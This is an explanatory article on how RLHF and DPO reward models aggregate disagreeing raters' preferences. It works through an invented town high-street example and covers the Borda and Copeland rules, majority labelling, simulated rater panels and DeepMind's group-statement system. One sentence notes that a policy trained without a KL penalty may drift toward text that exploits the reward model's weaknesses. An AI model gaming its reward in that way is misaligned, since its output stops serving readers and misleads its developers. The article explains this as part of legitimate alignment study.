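# Training reward models for language models on real and simulated group preferences

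## What does it mean to train a reward model on a group's preferences?

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a possible response and return one number estimating how desirable people would find that response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, which gives it fluency and knowledge but does not train it to give the replies people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

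Raters, the people who compare responses, often disagree. The reward model still gives each response a single score, so training it combines many people's preferences into one ordering, much as an election does. This is called preference aggregation. In ordinary training it is a by-product, but some developers do it deliberately, for instance to write a statement that a divided group could endorse. Some replace the group's members with language models that simulate them.

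RLHF became the standard method for training chatbots after OpenAI used it on GPT-3 in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors and training the reward model on their rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the finished model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this process aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

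Today RLHF is usually one stage among several. When a program can check an answer, as with mathematics or code that must pass tests, developers tend to train on the check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon in which RLHF comes last and handles open-ended quality, which has no hard check. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Developers therefore use preferences mainly for questions without a checkable answer, where people are most likely to disagree.

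### From ten comparisons to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should our town close its high street to cars?" The chatbot writes two responses. Response A recommends closing the street and gives reasons. Response B gives arguments for and against but makes no recommendation. Ten raters read both, and seven prefer A.

Raters compare responses because comparing them is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in one correct response, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

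To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers A to B, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to that prompt. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score equally, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

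Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the data:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of comparisons. In each comparison, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other response. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when it scores below.

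For the high street, the loss is lowest when the formula predicts the observed 70%, which happens when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The three dissenters count at this stage, since the gap would be larger without them, but the rewards don't record who they were or how strongly they felt.

Developers make a real reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjusting the whole network on thousands of prompts at once. Because the model computes scores instead of looking them up in a table, it can score responses that no rater has seen. The ten verdicts on the high street will also nudge its scores for answers about cycle lanes, and perhaps for any answer that declines to recommend something.

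The language model now trains against this scorer. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The aim is to find the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \rho,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

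Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. Prompts come from a collection $\rho$, and $y$ is a response from the policy. The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and is zero when they are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

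The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift towards text that exploits the scorer's weaknesses and is no better for readers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety, by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

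$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with the response's score. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model wrote A and B equally often and nothing else. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which mirrors the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 84% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 99.98% of the time. A group that split seven to three now has a chatbot that almost never gives the minority's answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, warn of this step in particular: a small gap in scores can move a great deal of probability, so mistakes that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.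 (They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here, so in their notation a larger $\beta$ means more drift.)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy, then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. In place of the reward model's score stands $s(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy is likelier than the starting model to write $y$ and negative when it is less likely. The loss becomes

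$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption and has the same optimum as RLHF on the ten high-street votes, so it still aggregates the group's preferences.

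### Error or conflict

A 70% preference for A could arise in two ways. A may be better by a fixed amount that each rater perceives imperfectly, so any rater might sometimes choose B. Or seven of ten raters may want a recommendation from a chatbot while three do not, and all ten would give the same answer if asked again. Minimizing the loss gives A a lead of 0.85 in both cases, and one answer per rater is not enough data to distinguish them.

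Ordinary RLHF treats disagreement among raters as error. Its critics say it assumes a "ground-truth reward function" that raters report with some noise. If so, pooling their labels is correct, because individual mistakes average out as the number of raters grows. Much current engineering makes this assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a "noise ratio" for public preference datasets by flagging suspect labels, and for some datasets the ratio is close to 50%. However, we can't tell from a flag alone whether a label is a mistake or a minority's considered choice.

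OpenAI's contractors, all of whom had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on judgments from four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The models therefore generalized well to other contractors recruited in the same way. Two contractors would still disagree on more than a quarter of judgments, and agreement rates do not explain why.

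In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined labels. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Response length played a part in 38% and 44% of the cases, an unclear prompt in about a fifth, and errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately when they checked one another's sorting, so these shares are approximate, but the shares would have to be far off for error to be the main cause. The researchers also trained standard reward models, which gave the winning response about as clear a lead on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

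On this second view, disagreement is information about the group. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the premise: "Two reasonable annotators may disagree." Training settles such conflicts, even if no one intends it to, because the way developers combine the labels decides which interpretations "remain visible to the learning system" (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026).

Some labels may fit neither story. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot. Raters may also be answering different questions, since "helpful" can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of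 prompts. They argue that one should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with others. Asking the same rater twice is one such check, and it would also help to separate the two stories about the high street, but most preference datasets do not allow it.

### Social choice theory

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, took its modern form in the 1950s with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that produces a consistent order from any set of individual rankings, places A above B when everyone does, and orders A and B based only on how people order those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Every other rule violates at least one condition,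 and much of the later work in the field compares which conditions different rules violate.

In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue for applying social choice theory to the training of AI systems. They describe ordinary RLHF as a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". On their argument, developers are already aggregating people's preferences, so they should choose deliberately whose feedback to collect, what form it takes and how to combine it.

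The same group preferences can produce different winners depending on how they are counted. In one example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options. C wins if options earn points for each place in the rankings, A wins if the option with the fewest first places is eliminated, and B wins under a rule based on head-to-head majorities. Reward model training also applies a counting rule. Under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by the points method, known as the Borda rule.

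### Pooling, predicting and simulating

Developers who want a model to reflect a group can involve the group at different points. The ten raters, now treated as residents of the town, illustrate the options.

**Pooling** combines the residents' labels before or during the training of one reward model. Putting all ten votes into the dataset gives A its lead of 0.85. Many developers first reduce the votes to the majority's choice, so the dataset records that A won but not that three residents disagreed. On this pair alone, the loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, without limit. Conitzer and colleagues propose a more deliberate version, in which a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, a chosen voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model is trained on the merged ranking. The choice of voting rule begins to matter with three responses, since most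 rules would follow the majority when there are only two.

**Predicting** keeps the residents apart for longer. A personalised reward model takes in the prompt, the response and some information about a person, such as age, occupation or a written opinion, and predicts that person's rating. A social welfare function, a formula that turns the members' ratings into one number for the group, then combines the predictions. Suppose the predicted ratings, out of ten, are these:

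| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven who prefer A | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the three who prefer B | 1 | 8 |
| Mean of all ten | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Median of all ten | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest of all ten | 1 | 5 |

The majority and the median still favour A. The mean favours B, because the three people who prefer B feel strongly and the seven who prefer A hardly care. A rule that protects the worst-off member also favours B. Developers could not have seen these differences from the votes alone. The method also lets them predict ratings for a sample that matches the whole town, which helps if too few of the raters were, for example, shopkeepers.

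Combining predicted ratings with a formula requires accurate predictions, and one resident's 8 has to mean roughly what another's does. The choice of formula also affects whether raters can gain by misreporting their ratings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the first rater lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. The median stays at 6 whatever that rater reports.

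**Simulating** means having a language model vote in a resident's place. A developer gives the model a short profile, perhaps of a 58-year-old who owns a shoe shop on the high street, and has it read both responses and vote. Ten profiles make a simulated panel, which can judge thousands of responses overnight. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a related design in which the chatbot drafts many candidate answers to each question, holds a simulated vote on them and returns the winner. Their simulated voters are predictors trained on real people's feedback, so simulating is not sharply distinct from the previous method. The important difference is how much human judgment each vote is based on. When a general-purpose language model votes from a profile, its vote may not be based on any judgment from the person described.

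If the simulated panel preferred A by nine to one, while real residents split seven to three, the same loss would give A a lead of 2.2 instead of 0.85. Nothing later in training would reveal the difference, so a developer who relies on such a panel has to compare its votes with those of real residents.

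## Which voting rule does an ordinary reward model apply?

Votes from real and simulated residents go into the same loss, so the same voting rule combines them. Under ideal conditions, it is the Borda rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, and the option with the most points wins. This is equivalent to scoring each option by its average win rate, which is the chance that a randomly drawn voter prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

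Suppose the chatbot writes a third response, C, which recommends keeping the high street open to cars. Response A still recommends closing it to cars, and B still gives both sides. A new panel of ten people ranks all three. Six rank A over B over C, and four rank B over C over A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
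| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins under the Borda rule, with 14 points to A's 12 and C's 4. But A beats both B and C by six votes to four. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes.

A reward model that learns from these votes puts B first. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The loss is then lowest when B scores 0.31 and C scores −1.24. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No three scores could fit the votes exactly. To match A's 60% win rate against each rival, B and C would both have to score 0.41 below A, but equal scores would predict an even split between B and C, and every rater prefers B to C. The scores with the lowest loss do preserve each response's average win rate.

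### Why the scores follow average win rates

Take one prompt with $n$ possible responses. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, and so many times that the developer knows the true share $P(y \succ z)$ of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. Apart from a constant factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is

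$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. At the minimum, a tiny change to any single score leaves the loss flat, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$. Each rival $z$ contributes two terms that contain $r(y)$, one for the raters who prefer $y$ and one for those who prefer $z$. Since the two shares add up to 1, these terms simplify to

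$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big] = 0$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the win rates the model predicts for $y$, and the $P$ terms are the win rates raters gave it. At the minimum, the two totals are equal for every response. For example, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true rates are 40% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but each pair averages 70%.

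It remains to show that a higher total means a higher score. The totals for two responses cover slightly different sets of rivals, because no response is its own rival. Adding $\tfrac12$ to both sides fixes this, as if each response had tied with itself, since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$:

$$\tfrac12 + \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = f\big(r(y)\big), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

The function $f$ is now the same for every response, and it always increases because $\sigma$ does. One response therefore scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate, so the reward model's ranking is the Borda ranking.

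The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equality between predicted and actual wins in 1929. He was rating chess players, and applied his method to the New York tournament of 1924, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. Zermelo also came up with the Bradley–Terry formula before Bradley and Terry did, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026). The same mathematics applies to an election if each voter's comparison of two options counts as one match, as in *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008).

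Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the formula actually generated the results. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the one above, which needs no such assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then proved it for RLHF. Their version covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the question they thought they were answering.

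If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters, they disagree only through error, and the choice of voting rule makes no difference. The response with the highest true score wins every majority vote and has the highest average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the same holds for other error distributions, provided that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Borda rule and majority voting can pick different winners only when disagreement has more structure than this kind of error, as it does among the ten residents.

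Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Raters compare a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a neural network cannot score each response independently of similar ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a simpler scorer, which adds up weighted features of a response, cannot reproduce the Borda rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing earlier work by Dai and Fleisig, adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a practically endless number of possible responses and changes while developers collect the data. The theorem identifies the ranking that the loss pushes a model towards, but how close a particular model comes to it has to be tested empirically.

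The ranking also depends on which responses the raters see. If developers draw responses at unequal rates, the Borda score becomes the chance of beating a response drawn at those rates. B owes its lead to its unanimous win over C, so it needs C to appear often. A little algebra shows that B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. If the chatbot drafted C less often than that, A would get the top score without any rater changing their mind. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the effect persists with unlimited comparisons. (Near-duplicate responses can exploit the same weakness.)

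### How majority labels change the winner

If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the dataset for the ten residents records only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. The six-to-four results look the same as the unanimous one.

The proof still works with every share $P(y \succ z)$ rounded to 1 or 0. A response's total is then the number of majority votes it wins, which is two for A, one for B and none for C. This is called the Copeland rule, and it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The data-cleaning step has therefore changed the group's choice from B to A, although the ten people and their opinions are the same. An engineer could easily clean the data this way without realising that it affects the outcome.

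As with a single pair, majority labels leave A without a finite best score, because it now wins every recorded comparison. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* covers such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on large scores, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$. The penalty adds another increasing term to $f$, so the proof still holds. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the loss averaged over the three pairs, A scores about 2.6, B 0 and C −2.6. The original votes needed no penalty, because each response lost some comparisons, with C sometimes beating A and A sometimes beating B, and this pattern of losses kept the best scores finite.

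The cleaned data thus give A a lead of 2.6 over B from a six-to-four vote. That lead predicts that 93% of raters prefer A.

### Compromise or blandness

The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses. Four residents rank B first and the other six rank it second, so nobody ranks it last. Six residents rank A first, but the other four rank it last. A council that didn't want its chatbot to alienate a large part of the town might well prefer B.

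Without C, the panel would choose A over B by six votes to four, so including C reverses their order under Borda. This violates Arrow's condition that a group's ordering of two options should depend only on how people order those two. The economist Eric Maskin defends Borda in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), arguing that the condition is too strict because third options carry information. The four residents who prefer B to A rank C between the two, whereas the six who prefer A to B rank nothing between them. An observer who knew only the rankings should expect the four to care more about the difference. Maskin relaxes Arrow's condition to let the number of options in between count, and proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the relaxed version along with several conditions that nearly all voting rules meet.

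The inference assumes that, before seeing the rankings, the observer has no reason to expect people to like one option more than another. That may be reasonable when designing a constitution for unknown future elections, but it is harder to defend for a reward model, because which responses fall between A and B depends on what the chatbot tends to write.

Critics of Borda object that it favors bland responses, since one that everyone finds tolerable can outscore a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how sharp this effect can be. They numbered the options from 0 to 1 and made each option below 0.8 worth its own number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops there from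 0.9 to 0.45. The reward model's learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

Shirali and colleagues call the problem "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with summaries. One third of users strongly want long summaries, another third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones:

| Value to users who | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
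| strongly want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| slightly prefer medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda score. This example is weaker evidence against Borda than it looks. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, as the researchers assume, only 50.3% prefer a medium summary to a short one, and the same share prefer it to a long one. Medium's lead in reward is about 0.01. It also wins both majority votes, so the Copeland rule would choose it too. The problem arises because comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, and majority labels would not fix that.

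Their other example uses real opinions from a survey in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated how Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party valued each answer. The Borda rule put the third answer on the scale first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. The average of the estimated values favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed Borda's winner, and the researchers found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. However, the respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing between a chatbot's responses. The survey makes it plausible that real disagreement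 can lead the two methods to different winners, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in training data.

### From scores to the chatbot's behaviour

Users see only the policy's responses, not the scores. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, which grows with the score. Responses with higher Borda scores therefore gain more relative to their starting probability. Shirali and colleagues prove the same ordering for DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which also trains directly on comparisons, uses the Borda score itself as its objective. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that RLHF, DPO and IPO are all equivalent when nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. Switching between these methods does not avoid the Borda rule.

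The ordering applies to the ratio between new and old probabilities. A response with a high Borda score can stay rare if the starting model almost never wrote it. For the ten residents, suppose that the starting model wrote all three responses equally often and that the reward model learned from the full votes:

| Strength of the penalty $\beta$ | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
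| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | under 1% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot gives response B 95% of the time, although six out of ten residents prefer A. B's reward is only 0.31 higher than A's, but dividing that difference by 0.1 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 21, by which training multiplies the odds of B over A. If the starting model had written A 21 times as often as B, the trained model would write them equally often.

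Majority labels make the result more one-sided. With the penalised scores from the cleaned data, the chatbot writes A 92% of the time even at $\beta = 1$, and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$. By contrast, moderate optimization would largely preserve the near-tie between the summaries. The share of medium summaries rises only from 33% to about 36% at $\beta = 0.1$, but it reaches 64% at $\beta = 0.01$.

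### When does training follow majorities?

All this makes RLHF look bad by the usual standards of social choice theory, yet RLHF produces chatbots that people like. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain this success in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that labels are expensive, so developers usually pay one person to judge each pair. Their main theorem assumes that every pair of responses to a prompt is labeled by exactly one rater, though different raters may label different pairs. Then, if one response beats all the others in the data, the reward model ranks it first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

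The proof is short. With one label per pair, every win rate in the data is either 1 or 0, as it is after majority labelling. The Borda and Copeland rules then count the same thing and cannot disagree. (Strictly, a response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score here either, so the theorem needs something like the penalty on large scores.)

However, the theorem's majority is a majority of the recorded labels, and each pair has only one label. Suppose that a large town divides as the ten residents do, and that a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. A beats both rivals in the data with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B beats both with probability 0.4 × 1, or 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so none of the three beats both others. The theorem holds in every case, yet the reward model is more likely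 to put B first than to put A first, even though most of the town prefers A. On average B wins 1.4 comparisons and A wins 1.2, which are the Borda totals again. A network that learns from many similar prompts will probably tend towards those averages, since it cannot treat each prompt separately.

As an example of how developers collect labels, Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of showing a contractor several responses to the same prompt. This gives every pair a label, as the theorem requires, but if one contractor ranks the whole set, the labels express that contractor's ranking rather than a group's majority. In the example town, A would come first for 60% of contractors and B for 40%. Some public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so Borda and majority voting agree on them anyway. Others, including the two whose individual votes Zhang and colleagues analysed, have several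 votes on each pair, so the assumption of one label per pair fails unless someone first reduces the votes to a single label. The proof also requires the same number of labels for every pair. In an earlier counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, which the paper discusses, training contradicts a consistent majority ranking because some pairs have more labels than others.

Xiao and colleagues are candid about the limits of their result. They call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of cost, and warn that it could disappear if developers began to collect several labels per pair. For that situation they propose a changed objective, which they call Copeland RLHF:

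$$\min_r \; -\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac12\big]\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when a majority prefers $y$ to $z$ and 0 otherwise. Some developers already use this majority labelling to clean their data, and the paper adds a justification for it. Majority labelling guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first, provided that the votes reflect the group. A reliable majority needs several raters per pair, which makes the method more expensive, and the paper lists the additional raters and data as its main limitation. To get the guarantee, the method also discards the size of each majority, so the reward model can no longer distinguish a narrow win from a unanimous one.

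The paper also questions whether a chatbot should pick a single winner at all. Its strictest standard, "group preference matching", divides the raters into subgroups with compatible preferences and gives each subgroup's favoured responses a share of the output proportional to the subgroup's size. For the ten residents, the chatbot would write A 60% of the time and B 40%. Ordinary reward modelling does not generally achieve this, so the researchers suggest reweighting the loss, using the share of raters who rank each response first as an approximation. Later training can also distort the split. Even if the reward model learned it perfectly, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

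## How can a model write a statement that a particular group would choose?

So far, the ten residents have judged responses that the chatbot wrote without knowing their views. A language model can also read the views of a group's members and write a group statement, a text meant to express a position they would jointly endorse. The members may not have time to read every possible draft, so a personalised reward model can choose among the drafts by predicting how each member would judge each one.

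Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and describe it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Each round starts with a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit.

1. Each member of a group of four or five people writes a short opinion.
2. A language model, the generator, reads the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
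3. A reward model reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for how much that member is likely to agree. It repeats this for every member and every candidate, which makes 80 scores for a group of five.
4. A social welfare function turns the members' scores for each candidate into one number for the group.
5. The system shows the group the candidate with the highest number. The members rate it from 1 to 7 for agreement and, separately, for quality.

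The system uses the reward model's scores only to pick the best of 16 drafts, so a developer can switch to another social welfare function without retraining anything. This is not RLHF, because the generator never trains against the reward model.

Both models learned from earlier participants. The researchers trained the generator on statements that people had rated highly for quality, and ignored the agreement ratings so that the drafts would keep taking different positions. For the reward model, they turned each person's agreement ratings into comparisons between pairs of statements, dropped the pairs rated only a point apart, and trained on the remaining 10,434 in the usual way. Each comparison included the opinion of the person who made it, so the model could learn that people with different opinions prefer different statements. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers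 excluded the third of participants whose two sets of ratings matched poorly.

One group of four answered the question "Should smoking be banned in the home?" Three members opposed a ban and one supported it. The system's statement favoured a ban in public places but not at home. The three opponents rated their agreement with it 5, 7 and 7, and the supporter rated it 3. The same language model, prompted with a few examples but without the extra training or the selection step, wrote a statement supporting a ban. The supporter rated that statement 6, and the opponents rated it 2, 3 and 3.

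### Mean, minimum or something in between

Bakker and colleagues take their social welfare functions from a family used in welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \;\;(\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \big(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n\big)^{1/n}$$

Here $u_i > 0$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$, and $n$ is the size of the group. The parameter $\alpha \ge 0$ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least satisfied members. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula is the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, its value approaches the lowest score in the group. This limit is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

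Suppose the reward model predicts that three members would rate one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5:

| Inequality parameter | 7, 7, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | Chosen statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (mean) | 5.33 | 5 | 7, 7, 2 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (geometric mean) | 4.61 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| $\alpha = 2$ (harmonic mean) | 3.82 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| $\alpha \to \infty$ (minimum) | 2 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

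The choice switches at an $\alpha$ just under 0.5, so even a mild aversion to inequality is enough to favour the second statement.

Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that different members' scores are comparable, but the training gives little reason to think so. The loss only compares two statements for the same person, so adding 10 to all of one person's scores would leave it unchanged. If the third member's scores were 10 points higher, the two statements would score 7, 7, 12 and 5, 5, 15. The first statement would still have the higher mean, 8.7 to 8.3. It would now also have the higher minimum, 7 to 5, although nobody's preferences had changed. The shift doesn't affect which statement has the higher mean because it adds the same amount to every statement's total.

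The researchers could not detect any benefit from choosing one function over another. They selected statements by the mean, the product and the minimum, then scored the group's real ratings by all three measures. If the choice mattered as intended, the statements selected by each function would score highest on that function's own measure, but none did. In the only difference clearly larger than chance, statements selected by the mean had higher minimum ratings than those selected by the minimum.

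Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean also raises the agreement of the least satisfied member, so the functions tend to favour similar statements. The arbitrary shifts between members' scores may also have contributed, since they can distort a ranking by the minimum but not one by the mean. The 16 drafts, which one model writes from the same opinions, may also seldom include a pair with scores as different as 7, 7, 2 and 5, 5, 5. The result suggests that changing the formula is not enough to protect a minority, though the formula could still matter with more varied drafts or better-calibrated scores.

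### Did the groups agree with their statements?

The study involved 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, across training and testing. In one test, excluding ties, groups gave the full system's statements a higher average rating in 79.9% of comparisons with statements from the same underlying model prompted with examples, and in 82.0% of comparisons with statements from that model prompted without examples.

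A win rate counts every win equally, however small the margin, so it says little about whether a group reached agreement. The researchers therefore looked at the rounds, about half of the total, in which members had started on different sides of the question. They counted how often every member at least "somewhat agreed" with a statement:

| How the statement was written | Unanimous support on divisive rounds |
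|---|---|
| Trained generator, best of 16 drafts | 40.8% |
| Trained generator, one draft | 31.9% |
| Prompted model, with examples | 31.6% |
| Prompted model, without examples | 33.8% |

With prompting alone, a model wrote a statement that everyone in the group agreed with about a third of the time. Training the generator further made no visible difference to this rate, but using the reward model to select statements raised it by about nine percentage points.

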